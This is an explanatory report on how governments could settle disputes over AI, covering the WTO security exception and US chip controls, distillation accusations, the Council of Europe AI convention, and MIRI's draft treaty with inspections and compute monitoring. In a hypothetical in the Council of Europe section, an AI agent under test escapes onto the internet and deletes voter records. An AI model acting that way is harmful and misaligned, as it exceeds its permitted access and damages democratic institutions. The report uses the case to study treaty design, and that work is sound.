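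The dispute is over how much of the clause the words "which it considers" cover. The United States applies them to the whole clause, including the three categories. On that reading, a panel can only record that a member has invoked the exception. In its *2025 Trade Enforcement Priorities Report* (2025), USTR treats this as a matter of sovereignty, arguing that each country "must have the power to decide, for itself" what its security requires.

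In 1949 Czechoslovakia, newly under communist rule, complained that American export licences discriminated against it. The GATT's members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1. During the debate, the British delegate said that every country must be the judge in the last resort of its own security. The case seems to support the American view, but the members still considered the complaint and voted on it, which would have been unnecessary if invoking the exception ended the matter. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024), a law review article, reviews this and later cases and concludes that governments never treated the clause as entirely self-judging.

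Until 2019, no WTO panel had ruled on whether it could review a member's security measures. Ukraine had complained in September 2016 that Russia was stopping Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory to reach Central Asia. The WTO's report, *Russia* (2019), lists seventeen other members that took part as third parties, including the United States and China. Russia argued, with American support, that the panel had no power to review its security measures.

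The panel disagreed, and read the clause in three steps:

1. Judges decide for themselves whether there was a war or other emergency. An emergency can be armed conflict, the threat of it, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic quarrels are not enough unless they also raise military or public-order concerns.
2. The state chooses which security interests are essential, but must do so in good faith. It has to explain them in more detail the further the situation is from armed conflict.
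3. The state also decides what is necessary. Judges ask only whether it is plausible that the measure protects the interests the state has named.

Russia passed the test because the fighting in Ukraine was plainly an emergency, and the panel thought it irrelevant who had caused it. This made the test easy to pass for governments that really are in a conflict, including one that started it.

The United States lost under a stricter version in December 2022. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye had challenged the tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium that President Trump imposed in 2018 on national security grounds. The United States mainly argued that a worldwide glut of steel threatened the industry its armed forces relied on. In the report on China's complaint (WTO, 2022), the panel accepted that the glut worried many governments but did not find that it amounted to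 an emergency in international relations. The panel held that an emergency had to be at least comparable to a war in its effect on relations between states.

Another panel considered the exception that month in a dispute over Hong Kong. The United States had ordered importers to label goods from Hong Kong as made in China after Beijing suppressed the city's democracy movement. The panel ruled that relations had not come close enough to a breakdown to count as an emergency. USTR replied that a country cannot be expected to wait "until it is too late to act".

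### Would the chip controls pass?

Nobody has applied these rulings to chips in a WTO case, so the last column is a forecast.

| Step | Russia's transit ban | US metal tariffs | US chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| War or emergency | Yes, the conflict in Ukraine | No, only a glut of steel | Doubtful |
| Essential security interest | Yes | Panel did not need to decide | Very probably |
| Plausible link | Yes | Panel did not need to decide | Probably, but weaker for chips now on sale to China |

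Showing that there was an emergency is the hardest step. Commerce issued the first controls two months after China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan, and the 2019 panel's phrase "heightened tension or crisis" could describe that autumn fairly well. The situation probably falls short of the 2022 standard, because the two countries kept their embassies open and traded hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of goods that year. Newer controls are even harder to defend as emergency measures. The latest took effect on 19 November 2026, the day of the friendly Shenzhen meeting.

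IELP Blog's *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports* (2022) raises the question of whether the United States would have done better in the metal cases if it had invoked a different emergency. For chips, it could also invoke a different category, trade that supplies a military establishment, which doesn't require an emergency. American officials have said since 2022 that China uses advanced chips to design weapons and plan operations, and that its army can draw on civilian companies. China would answer that most buyers want the chips for shopping sites and chatbots. No WTO panel has decided how closely a sale must be connected to the military, and a test that covered civilian chips because a soldier might one day use them would also cover trucks and cement.

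The United States should have little trouble showing an essential security interest, since few such interests are more central than protecting its forces and population from better Chinese weapons. It would have to avoid relying on the argument, often made by American officials, that the controls preserve the country's lead in AI, because much of that lead is commercial.

A plausible link is easy to show, but American policy has made it somewhat harder. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes this easing as part of a wider de-escalation in which the United States kept its controls on the best chips and China suspended its own on rare earths. China's lawyers would ask how a chip that was too dangerous to sell one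 year could be sold the next for a share of the revenue. The controls on the best chips would probably still meet the standard.

The standing of the rulings is uncertain too. WTO members adopted the 2019 report but never adopted the 2022 reports, and panels don't have to follow earlier reports, adopted or not. A panel on chips could return to the more lenient test, and the United States might then win.

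### Appeals to an empty bench

If China won, the United States could appeal to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and needs three judges to hear a case. American governments of both parties have refused to let the WTO fill vacancies, and the body lost its quorum in December 2019 and its last member a year later. USTR's *2026 Trade Policy Agenda and 2025 Annual Report* (2026) confirms that the body had no members at the end of 2025. It also gives the American reason for the refusal, which is that the judges had spent more than twenty years adding to what members had agreed. James Bacchus, an American who once sat on the body, suspects that the motive is to avoid sanctions over the metal tariffs, which he argued, in an article that Kanth quotes, could have reached billions of dollars a year.

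A panel's ruling binds the parties only after the members adopt it. Adoption is almost automatic, but if either side appeals, the members must wait for the appeal to finish. There are no judges to hear appeals, so an appeal blocks adoption indefinitely. The losing country then has no duty to change its policy, and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate with tariffs.

The United States appealed the metal rulings in January 2023. *米国－通商拡大法232条鉄鋼・アルミ措置* (小林, 2024), a summary for Japan's trade ministry, calls this an "empty appeal". China had answered the metal tariffs with tariffs of its own. A panel found those unlawful too in August 2023, and China made the same kind of appeal the next month. Each government now has a ruling that the other broke the rules, and neither can enforce its ruling.

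China would have to wait until mid-2028 for such a ruling on chips if a panel were set up early in 2027 and took as long as the one in a more recent case. In March 2024 China complained about American tax credits for clean energy. It got a panel that September and won in January 2026. The United States appealed less than a month later, leaving the decision in what South Centre's *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026) calls a legal void.

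To get appeals decided despite the vacancy, some members have promised, under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators, whose decision is final. The European Union, China, Japan, Brazil and Singapore have joined, but the United States has not. In July 2025 arbitrators decided an EU appeal against China over its treatment of companies that own patents essential to technical standards. China IPR's *The WTO's Arbitral Decision on Chinese SEP Practices in DS/611* (2025) describes their decision as much better than the original panel's.

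China could therefore get a binding ruling on Dutch or Japanese chip controls, but not on American ones. The Netherlands and Japan both restrict exports of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the arrangement covers a case against either of them (for the Dutch controls, China would sue the EU). China isn't known to have brought such a case. It may not want to push two hesitant partners closer to Washington, and Japan could respond with a case about rare earths.

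### Who could judge a copied model?

In a dispute over copied models, the United States would be the complainant. A company can copy a model through distillation, which means sending the stronger model a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers, without breaking in or seeing the original's files.

On 8 September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" copying (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). China rejected the charge. The two governments had already discussed the matter in July, when Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). That defence is largely right, since American companies distil their own large models to make cheaper ones. It also suggests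 that the governments disagree partly about whether the conduct was wrong, which a better investigation would not settle.

They also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The companies whose models are copied have the clearest claim. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models, so a customer who does it breaks a contract. An American court could hear the case, but it would first have to establish who was behind the accounts, which may be in false names or belong to a reseller. A Chinese court might then refuse to enforce the judgment. The US government isn't a party to the contract, so it can't sue over it at home or abroad.

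Trade secrets are a more promising route to the WTO. Its agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) obliges members to protect secret business information from dishonest commercial practices, including breach of contract. But the companies sell their models' answers to anyone who pays, so the answers are hardly secret. American lawyers would have to argue that millions of answers together reveal something secret, such as how the model reasons. Even then, China's duty is to give foreign companies adequate laws and courts. The United States would have to show that those laws and courts had failed, and its case would be stronger if an American company had already sued in China and lost.

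Copyright offers less protection. The US Copyright Office does not register text that a machine wrote without a human author, so a chatbot's answers may have no copyright owner. American AI companies have also argued in US courts that training on other people's books is lawful, which makes it harder for them to object when others train on their chatbots' answers.

A claim outside trade law would have to show that China's government directed the six companies or failed in some duty to stop them, and no treaty clearly forbids what they did. The United States is therefore most likely to respond unilaterally, for example by adding the companies to the Commerce Department's blacklist. By June, the department had delayed listing more than 100 other Chinese companies, according to a Reuters report cited in Mayer Brown's *Trump's China Visit Will Likely Extend Trade Truce* (2026). If it did blacklist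 the six, China could complain to the WTO and the United States would invoke Article XXI, leaving the two countries in the same position as in their dispute over chips.

### The November rule on rented chips

Chinese companies that could not import the best chips rented computing time on them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia, which was legal because the chips never entered China. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule to stop this. According to the BIS (2026) press release, the rule was, unusually, written by the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury also leads the AI talks with China, which exclude chips.

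Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre anywhere now needs an American licence for advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the United States fears smugglers will divert them. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt from the licence requirement for those five countries.

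The rule sets a threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance for some of this access, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than a leading laboratory uses to train a model. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

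China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, EconoTimes reported. As of early December, there were no public reports that it had taken any or filed a new case at the WTO. It could add the rule to DS615 or file a new case, but an appeal in either would go to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members.

The five other countries might have better cases than China. A Malaysian data centre could lose its Chinese customers because of an American rule, and the United States can't easily claim an emergency in its relations with Malaysia or Brazil. It would presumably point to its tensions with China instead. It would also have to justify exempting American-owned buyers, because the exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. It could truthfully reply that it can supervise its own companies more closely.

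China might also base a complaint on the WTO's services agreement, since renting out computing power is a service. That agreement has its own security exception, as does TRIPS. According to teaching materials from the Jean Monnet Program (2025), the drafters kept both exceptions very close to Article XXI, so the same arguments would arise.

However, all five governments have reasons not to complain. They need American licences for the chips their data centres run on, and the government that grants those licences would also answer any complaint.

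### The Board of Trade

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi also agreed to set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The Board of Trade is to manage ongoing trade between the two countries, according to USTR's June announcement (USTR, 2026). USTR asked the public which "non-sensitive products" might benefit from tariff changes. The two sides have been working on a list of products worth 30 billion dollars, which will include farm goods, according to ICAS (2026), a Washington institute that studies US-China relations.

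Advanced chips are highly sensitive products, so they fall outside the board's published purpose. Mayer Brown notes that neither government mentioned American export controls in its account of the May summit, and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said the governments had not discussed controls on chips. Nothing published gives the board power to rule on complaints or to hear them from companies.

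Chip rules could still come before the board indirectly. ICAS reports that China has signalled it would cut tariffs on a wider range of goods if the United States stopped extending its blacklists and export controls. An American official who refused to discuss a chip rule might then have to explain to soybean farmers why China had not lowered its tariffs.

This kind of bargaining has done more for China than its WTO case has. The United States relaxed its controls on the H200 after China restricted the rare earths that American factories need. Brazil and Malaysia have no comparable leverage, so a WTO ruling, if it had any effect, would help them much more than it would help China.

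### Should judges review security measures?

One argument for keeping security out of court is that a panel may lack the evidence it needs. Article XXI also allows a member to withhold any information whose disclosure it considers harmful to its essential security. A panel on chips might never see the intelligence on how the Chinese army uses them, and three trade lawyers would not be well placed to assess it anyway. Governments are also unlikely to obey a ruling they think endangers them. The United States rejected the metal rulings at once, and each such refusal makes later ones easier.

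USTR's complaint about the Hong Kong ruling is especially strong in the case of AI. Governments adopt chip controls years before the weapons they fear exist, and a test that requires something close to a breakdown in relations would allow the controls only when they were nearly useless.

On the other side, the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, warns of a "black hole" in which the exceptions become the rules. American practice since 2018 supports this warning. USTR's own list of cases shows it has argued that the tariffs on Canadian steel, the tariffs on Canadian cars, and the April 2025 tariffs on imports from nearly every country are matters of national security that no panel may review. It also reserved the right to make that argument about the clean-energy tax credits. If the exceptions cover all of these measures, they could probably cover almost any trade restriction.

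The 2019 test handles this problem fairly well. Under it, Russia could decide what its security required, provided there was a real emergency and a plausible connection between that emergency and its measures. Tariffs on Canadian cars would be hard to justify even under that standard, while most controls on the best chips might well pass, especially if judges also accepted the argument about military supply. By accepting review, the United States would probably lose more freedom over tariffs than over chips, which may explain why it refuses.

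A compromise would let a government keep its security measure but compensate the countries it hurts. GATT rules already allow a member to complain that another's lawful measure has deprived it of benefits it could reasonably expect. If the complaint succeeds, the other government doesn't have to withdraw the measure, but the two must agree on some adjustment, such as lower tariffs on other goods. Under this approach, China could not force Nvidia to sell it chips but might win better terms for its exports of batteries or clothes. Judges would have to estimate the value of the lost chips, but they would not have to decide whether the danger was real.

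That would be easier for Washington to accept than a ruling on its security, but the losing side could still appeal to an Appellate Body that has no members, leaving the dispute unresolved. According to *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, negotiators trying to restore the Appellate Body have found that Article XXI itself is one of the main obstacles. Before it lets the WTO appoint any judges, the United States wants a guarantee that they will not review its security measures.

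## Consultation clauses in AI treaties, signed and proposed

Governments can agree in a treaty on how to handle accusations about AI before anyone makes one, so the next victim would not have to search for a venue as Australia did. The first binding international treaty on AI, from the Council of Europe, gives an accusing government little more than a right to talk. Researchers have drafted much tougher procedures for a treaty to halt dangerous AI development, but even under those procedures, an American accusation against China could end in deadlock.

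### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The parties promise to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also adopt measures to identify and reduce risks, including testing systems before their first use where appropriate.

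The Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) creates a Conference of the Parties, where governments discuss problems, exchange information and recommend how to interpret the convention. The Council's Secretary General convenes the Conference when necessary, and must do so if a majority of the parties or the Council's Committee of Ministers asks, but a single government can't call a meeting by itself.

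Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the convention to public bodies and private companies. These reports cover a government's laws and policies, and parties have no duty to report incidents.

The one-sentence article on disputes requires parties that disagree about the convention to seek a settlement through negotiation or "any other peaceful means of their choice", which can include the Conference.

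Article 3 excludes most security matters from the scope of the Council of Europe convention. A party need not apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not apply to national defence. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It still covers criminal attacks and runaway commercial agents if they affect any of these three.

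The convention is not in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel. Only the European Union had ratified, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and the EU is not a member. If the other four were completed in December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027. China has not signed. It took no part in the drafting, so it could join only by an invitation that every existing party approved.

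### A complaint by Iceland against Norway

Suppose the convention is in force and Iceland and Norway have both joined. A Norwegian company is testing an unreleased AI agent, which gets onto the internet and deletes several thousand names from Iceland's electoral roll.

Iceland has a good initial argument that Norway failed to make the company manage an obvious risk. Norway might describe the test as research on an unreleased system, but a test that can delete voter records plainly has the potential to interfere with democracy. Norway also declared when it signed that it would apply the convention's principles to private companies. A breach would be harder to prove against Ukraine, which promised only "other appropriate measures".

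Iceland asks for the company's logs. The parties must exchange relevant information, but only "as appropriate", and the convention sets no deadline. After months without success, Iceland persuades a majority of the parties to request a meeting of the Conference. The Conference recommends interpreting the convention to cover tests like this one, but Norway disagrees.

The procedure ends with the recommendation, and nothing in the convention lets Iceland take Norway to a court or an arbitrator without Norway's agreement. The recommendation may still help, because Norway cares about its reputation on human rights and would probably rather tighten its rules than defend the company for years. A government less concerned about its reputation could ignore it.

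The convention would help Iceland even less if the agent belonged to Norway's intelligence service, because Norway would invoke the national security exclusion. Iceland could answer that the exclusion doesn't apply because tampering with another country's electoral roll breaks international law, but no one has the authority to decide who is right. Trade panels, by contrast, have at least claimed the power to review such pleas. If the Norwegian army ran the agent, Iceland could not use the convention at all.

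### The 2025 draft from MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, thinks that AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone if companies built it with anything like today's methods. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the AI race as a coordination problem, because nobody gains from AI that escapes human control but no state wants to fall behind.

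*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text written for MIRI. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a much narrower definition than that of the Trump administration's "super intelligence". The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. Governments would have to declare every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

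A technical body would do the daily work under an Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China. Any party could raise a concern, even about an ambiguous situation. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain itself. The complainant could then ask the Council for help, including a challenge inspection (a short-notice inspection of a suspected site).

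The Council's evidence could include chip registers, readings from monitored data centres, satellite images and other intelligence, interviews with researchers, and reports from whistleblowers, to whom the parties would offer asylum. If it found a breach, the Council could demand closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include sabotage by hacking and military strikes on data centres.

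The Council acts by consensus, so China and the United States would each have to approve an inspection on its own territory and then agree that it had broken the treaty.

Suppose American analysts suspect that 2,000 undeclared H100s are running in a Chinese warehouse. By the drafters' estimate, 16 of these chips would need about two years to reach the banned amount of training, so 2,000 would need about six days. China has five days to reply. The Council then has no deadline for its decision, and China can refuse the inspection. If China agrees, it has another 24 hours to give inspectors access, and by then the run would be over. The procedure would not have stopped the run, though one such run might do little harm, because the drafters set the limit well below the level they thought dangerous.

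The draft allows for a deadlock. A party with "credible evidence" could take Protective Actions without the Council's permission, as a last resort, and the Council would review them afterwards, again by consensus. Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines would persuade governments to wait for a ruling before they act. But if the accused party blocks the ruling, the accuser has to choose between economic pressure and an attack. The parties also promise not to retaliate against measured Protective Actions, but China and the United States seem unlikely to keep that promise if a missile hits one of their data centres.

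The consensus rule works much better for declared training runs. A medium-sized run can't begin until both countries' inspectors approve it, so disagreement stops the run. Negotiators could treat suspicions the same way, for example by requiring a government to switch off a disputed site until inspectors have visited it.

### Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention

Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure in their MIRI draft on the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which has 193 parties. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also drew on the convention. The table compares the MIRI draft with Article IX of the convention.

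| Step | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may raise a doubt | Any party | Any party |
| Time to explain | 10 days | 5 days, after an acknowledgement within 36 hours |
| If the answer is poor | The Council can have experts study the evidence, and the complainant can ask for a special session | The Council can ask for more documents and hold closed technical sessions |
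| Who may demand an inspection | Any party, at any time | Any party may ask, but the Council must agree |
| Who can stop it | Three-quarters of the Council within 12 hours, without the votes of the two sides | Either Council member |
| Notice | At least 12 hours before inspectors reach the country | 24 hours to grant access |
| After a finding | The Council takes measures or makes recommendations to all the parties | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions or Protective Actions |

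The convention's Executive Council has 41 members, and an accused government would need the support of at least 30 or so to block an inspection. If the inspection goes ahead, the government can still protect its secrets. Under the convention's verification annex, it can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site, and they can stay for 84 hours unless it agrees to more. It may also cover equipment and lock away papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. A complainant that still has doubts after 60 days can ask for a special session of all the parties.

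A former chief inspector at the organisation that runs the Chemical Weapons Convention calls challenge inspections the convention's most significant feature (Gade, 2013), but no government is known to have requested one since the convention took effect in 1997.

Governments have used the milder procedure. In October 2021, 45 of them sent Russia formal questions about the nerve-agent poisoning of Alexei Navalny, an opposition politician. Russia replied within the ten days, but the governments complained that it had not answered their questions. In Syria, inspectors investigated chemical attacks through a special mission that the organisation's head set up in 2014. The parties voted 82 to 24 in 2018 to let the organisation say who was responsible, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's right to vote. A consensus rule would have prevented both decisions, because Syria and Russia opposed them.

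A government has several reasons not to request a challenge inspection. The request may reveal what its spies know. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused government moved the chemicals the day before, that government can claim the inspection cleared it. It may also respond with a request of its own. Supporters say the possibility of an inspection deters cheating, which may well be true, but the absence of requests can't prove it.

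This history suggests that an AI treaty should rely as little as possible on accusations. The MIRI draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, but no challenge inspection has ever taken place under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft's permanent inspectors at declared data centres look more promising. Their presence would be routine, like the navies' annual reviews, so no country would have to accuse another to send them.

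### Two other designs

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has an earlier draft treaty that divides power differently. Under its Article III, all parties sit in a conference that elects the Executive Council and considers the compliance cases the Council reports to it. Brazil or Kenya would have a say over an American breach. This is fairer and closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the United States and China would have less reason to join a body in which small countries could outvote them.

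Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, focuses on how such an agreement should end. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries have agreed to cap the computing power used in training, and that none of them can switch off another's chips. A new organisation would spend a fixed period working out the conditions for raising the cap. It might ask a council of experts whether AI had become safe enough, but Finke warns that governments could disagree with the council and see it as a limit on their sovereignty.

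This design has no complaint procedure. A government that lost faith in the agreement could withdraw by stating the extraordinary events that led it to do so. Finke suggests four months' notice, roughly the time the fastest builders have taken to build a large AI data centre. The members would then have time to respond if an outsider suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up. Finke does not settle who would judge whether a withdrawal was legitimate. This question has caused trouble before, since the UN does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A member that cheated could face sanctions or referral to the Security Council, but Finke expects loss of reputation to be the main deterrent.

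Four months' notice is short for a treaty about a danger to everyone. A government that wanted to race could give notice, spend the four months preparing, and start training the day its withdrawal took effect. Finke allows withdrawal because states probably prefer agreements they can leave, and are more likely to break one that takes away too much of their sovereignty.

### What inspectors could check

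Whoever judges a complaint needs evidence that the accuser will believe and that the accused can provide without giving up important secrets. For AI, these two requirements often conflict. The surest way to learn what a data centre has trained is to examine the model, but that access could let a rival copy the weights and so steal the product. An inspection could also expose military work, because the same data centre may be processing satellite images for an army.

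The largest data centres are the easiest for outsiders to detect. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use, and that intelligence services can probably find sites with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They propose a limit of 16, so a country could hide many illegal clusters that only a sales record or a whistleblower would reveal.

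New chips are easier to track than old ones because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Inspectors at a few factories could count most new AI chips as they left, although China is building its own supply chain. Beijing would not accept Taiwan as a party, but the drafters point out that Taiwan already admits international nuclear inspectors under a special arrangement. A similar arrangement for chips would give Taiwan duties but not necessarily any right to complain.

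Inspectors then have to find out what the chips are doing. They can measure a building's electricity, heat and network traffic from outside the machines. Training normally requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could insist on slow cables. They could also ask the operator to declare each job, then rerun a sample themselves to see whether the results match. If they did this inside the data centre, the model would never have to leave the building.

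Chips that could report securely on their own use would reduce the need for foreign inspectors on site. In 2024, Onni Aarne and others estimated that good versions would take two to five years to develop. A year later, Scher and colleagues kept the same estimate because they saw no significant progress. Until such chips exist, they want facilities to have inspectors on site or be powered off.

The proposed treaty's safeguards for secrets are only partly convincing. Inspectors may not carry data out of a training site, and military data centres can have fewer foreign visitors and more automatic monitoring. Yet the technical body can request copies of a model during and after training. Under one article, governments will not get access to models they did not train, but another bars the technical body from withholding anything from the United States and China. Negotiators would have to resolve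 this contradiction before any American company handed over files. The proposal does list leaks of sensitive information among its risks.

Recent research has concentrated on the gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that earlier studies had not worked out where checks stop being feasible as a violation needs less computing power. It splits the problem into three:

- stopping people and chips from escaping the control system
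- stopping anyone from acquiring new computing power outside it
- finding capacity that somebody has already hidden

Better training methods make all three harder. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a job that needed 16 H100s would need less than one three years later.

This is why they would also ban research into better training methods, which inspectors would find much harder to check than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how to verify such a ban. For now, testing new ideas takes computing power, and few people can advance the frontier. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at roughly 5,000, few enough to interview, but AI systems are likely to take over much of their work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier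 AI Research* also leaves open which research a treaty should forbid, a question that would cause many disputes and that no measurement can settle.

Inspectors would have even more trouble with finished models. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. It is much harder to say that about the unreleased models that found the cryptographic weaknesses announced this December. A treaty signed now would probably have to control what existing models do as well as the training of new ones, and the drafters expected controlling existing models to require more invasive checks.

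*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) is more optimistic, and argues that governments can limit AI development in ways that others, including independent auditors, can verify. This is probably right for the biggest data centres, but the evidence is much weaker for small clusters and for research.

### Objections and the drafters' replies

One objection to the MIRI draft is that it leaves the chips in place. A government that broke out of the treaty could turn declared data centres back to training and might finish before anyone stopped it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and the factories could lengthen the time this takes to a decade or more. They chose not to require this because people benefit from running existing models. They are optimistic that good monitoring and a real willingness to enforce the treaty would be enough,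 and they would gather the chips at known sites where others could disable them.

That reply is reasonable for a small country. It is weaker for the United States or China, because both have nuclear weapons and neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking a far worse disaster. Between those two, the treaty would depend mostly on whether each still believed that superintelligence would kill its own people too.

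Governments might also abuse the complaints procedure to spy on rivals or disrupt their companies. The MIRI draft guards against this with its annual limit on inspections, inspectors approved by both sides, and a rule that inspectors pass on only what concerns the treaty. A government that takes Protective Actions must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and others can complain if it misuses these actions. The chemical convention also lets its Council consider charging the costs of an abusive challenge inspection to the government that requested it. No government has ever requested a challenge inspection, so drafters should probably worry more about governments failing to raise concerns than about many false complaints. But governments do sometimes make accusations for political effect, and Russia's case over biological laboratories in Ukraine looked a lot like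 one.

The power to attack is more open to abuse, and a government could use it as a pretext to cripple a rival's industry. The draft bases this power on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack that "occurs", and many governments reject pre-emptive strikes. A country outside the treaty would not have accepted the draft's wider reading. Scher and colleagues reply that states will act to protect themselves whatever a treaty says, and that spelling out the conditions deters cheating and restrains the attackers.

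Critics also object that the treaty concentrates power, because the two Council members could together amend it and bind every other party. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement because it reflects who leads in AI and because two governments can change the rules faster than a hundred. They expect that other powerful states might join the Council later. A country like India might prefer to stay outside the treaty until it had a seat.

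The treaty's monitoring includes lists of researchers and control over large computers, which governments could also use against their own citizens. The drafters argue that the present course is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That argument will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, but others will first want firm limits on the monitoring. The draft mostly leaves those limits to each country's law.

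Scher and colleagues accept that neither the US nor China has the will to sign such a treaty today, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Ordinary Americans may be more ready for one than their government. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But even its scenario for a joint slowdown begins only after a "warning shot".

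## Why states withhold information and refuse outside judges

MIRI's drafters believe that advanced AI could kill everyone, yet their treaty lets the United States and China block inspections on their own territory. This is normal practice. Governments seldom let outsiders judge their security decisions, and they tell rivals as little as they can. Researchers have studied both habits, mostly in treaties on trade and weapons, and much of what they found probably applies to AI.

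### Who decides what counts as a threat

A government that lets judges decide a security question takes a risk the judges don't share. If a court wrongly rules that a foreign AI system is harmless, the country could be attacked with it. States therefore treat the right to decide what threatens them as a central part of sovereignty.

States do accept outside judges on other subjects. *If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions* (Koremenos 2007) examined a random sample of treaties on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found that about half had a clause on disputes. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009) described the project's sample as 145 treaties, of which 71 were on economics and only 25 on security.

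About half of the treaties still had a dispute clause after Koremenos enlarged the sample to 234. According to Koremenos's *(Re)discovering the continent* (2016), less than a third of environmental treaties had one, compared with about twice that share of human rights treaties. Koremenos found these clauses more often where cooperation was difficult, for instance because each side was tempted to cheat or a later government might regret the promise.

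That explanation fits security treaties poorly, since they often lack formal punishment clauses even though states can gain a lot by cheating. Koremenos (2012), in *What's Left Out and Why?*, found such clauses in only 17 percent of security treaties, compared with 46 percent of economic treaties and 44 percent of human rights treaties. Even the 17 percent overstates how many provide for punishment, because it includes treaties that merely let a party complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any action.

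Koremenos argues that states sometimes deliberately leave punishment out of an agreement, even though everyone understands that violations could be punished. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no punishment clause, but a country caught building a bomb can still expect to be punished. An AI agreement between the United States and China could work the same way, with tighter chip controls as the unwritten penalty. Unwritten penalties suit powerful countries best, because a country like Kenya could hardly threaten the United States or China.

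A count of dispute clauses also combines those that only encourage friendly negotiation with those that require the parties to go to court. In *The Cost of Credibility*, Guzman (2002) counted only treaties that required a decision by a disinterested third party, and found 20 out of 100. Twelve of those 20 protected foreign investments, leaving eight on all other subjects.

If courts fill gaps in treaties, then less complete treaties should send disputes to courts or arbitrators more often. Koremenos (2009) later tested this with two measures of completeness. One showed no relationship (a correlation of -0.03) and the other a strong one (-0.45). The theory has some support, but that support depends on how researchers score a treaty's completeness.

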